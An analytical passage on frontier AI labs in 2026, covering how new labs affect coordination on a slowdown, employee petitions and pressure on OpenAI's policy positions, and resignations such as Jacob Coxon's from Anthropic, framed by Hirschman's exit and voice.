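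The chief executive of a minor lab could hardly have drawn such a response, which is good evidence that being at the frontier gave Amodei influence. But agreeing in public is much easier than slowing down, and Google's four releases that autumn show no obvious change of pace. Those releases are an imperfect guide, because Google must have started work on the models before September.

Anthropic seems to have both raised safety standards and sped up the AI race. Nobody can say by how much, since OpenAI and Google would have competed with each other anyway. A new safety-minded lab would probably have a smaller effect on both, because Anthropic already fills the role of the careful competitor and a lab far behind the leaders puts little pressure on them.

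New labs make it harder to agree on a slowdown. Three companies form three pairs of rivals that must trust each other, while eight form 28. If only the leaders slowed down, well-funded new labs could use the time to catch up, so the leaders would want those labs to accept the same limits.

### Researchers who press their employers

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

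The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, so support came from management as well as staff. They made up a much smaller share of staff than the 97% of OpenAI employees who signed the November 2023 letter. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees by September, they would have been only 22% of its staff.

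By October some researchers were openly opposing their employers' policies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

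An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. Sources close to the AI companies also mentioned growing public hostility to AI. Employees have an interest in claiming credit for the change, so their accounts don't prove that they caused it. But at least one OpenAI investor seems to take pressure from employees seriously, saying that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

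On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the trust it needed to keep its systems safe.

Mills reported in November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

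The companies were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Doing so would directly affect new labs, because they rely on renting the leaders' models as research agents.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The possibility of leaving can give a complaint more force, but the people who care most may be the first to go.

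Top researchers at these labs have leverage because they are scarce, and Curi adds that some have favourable vesting schedules, so they lose less if they resign over a dispute. A credible offer from investors or another lab strengthens their position further, as Microsoft's offer did for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

Departures can also weaken the critics who remain. If 20 of a lab's 100 researchers are seriously worried about safety and ten of them leave, the share who are worried falls from 20% to 11%. OpenAI lost much of its safety-minded leadership when the Amodeis left, and its former safety lead Jan Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024. These departures did not silence OpenAI's internal critics, though, as its staff still pressed the company hard in 2026.

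Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how much influence one person can have by leaving. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he resigned two months before his shares were due to vest. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him but stayed. Stanciuc quotes Hubinger as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10% and that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

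Amodei called for a slowdown four days after the resignation, and Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, notes the close timing. Amodei had already signed the July statement, however, so Coxon may have influenced the timing of his call more than its message.

Coxon left the industry instead of founding a lab. The option to raise money for a new lab is most useful to researchers who want to build AI differently. Those who want less AI built can threaten to resign, but starting another lab would add to the race they object to. Their leverage will also shrink if AI agents take over more of the research, because executives will need fewer researchers.
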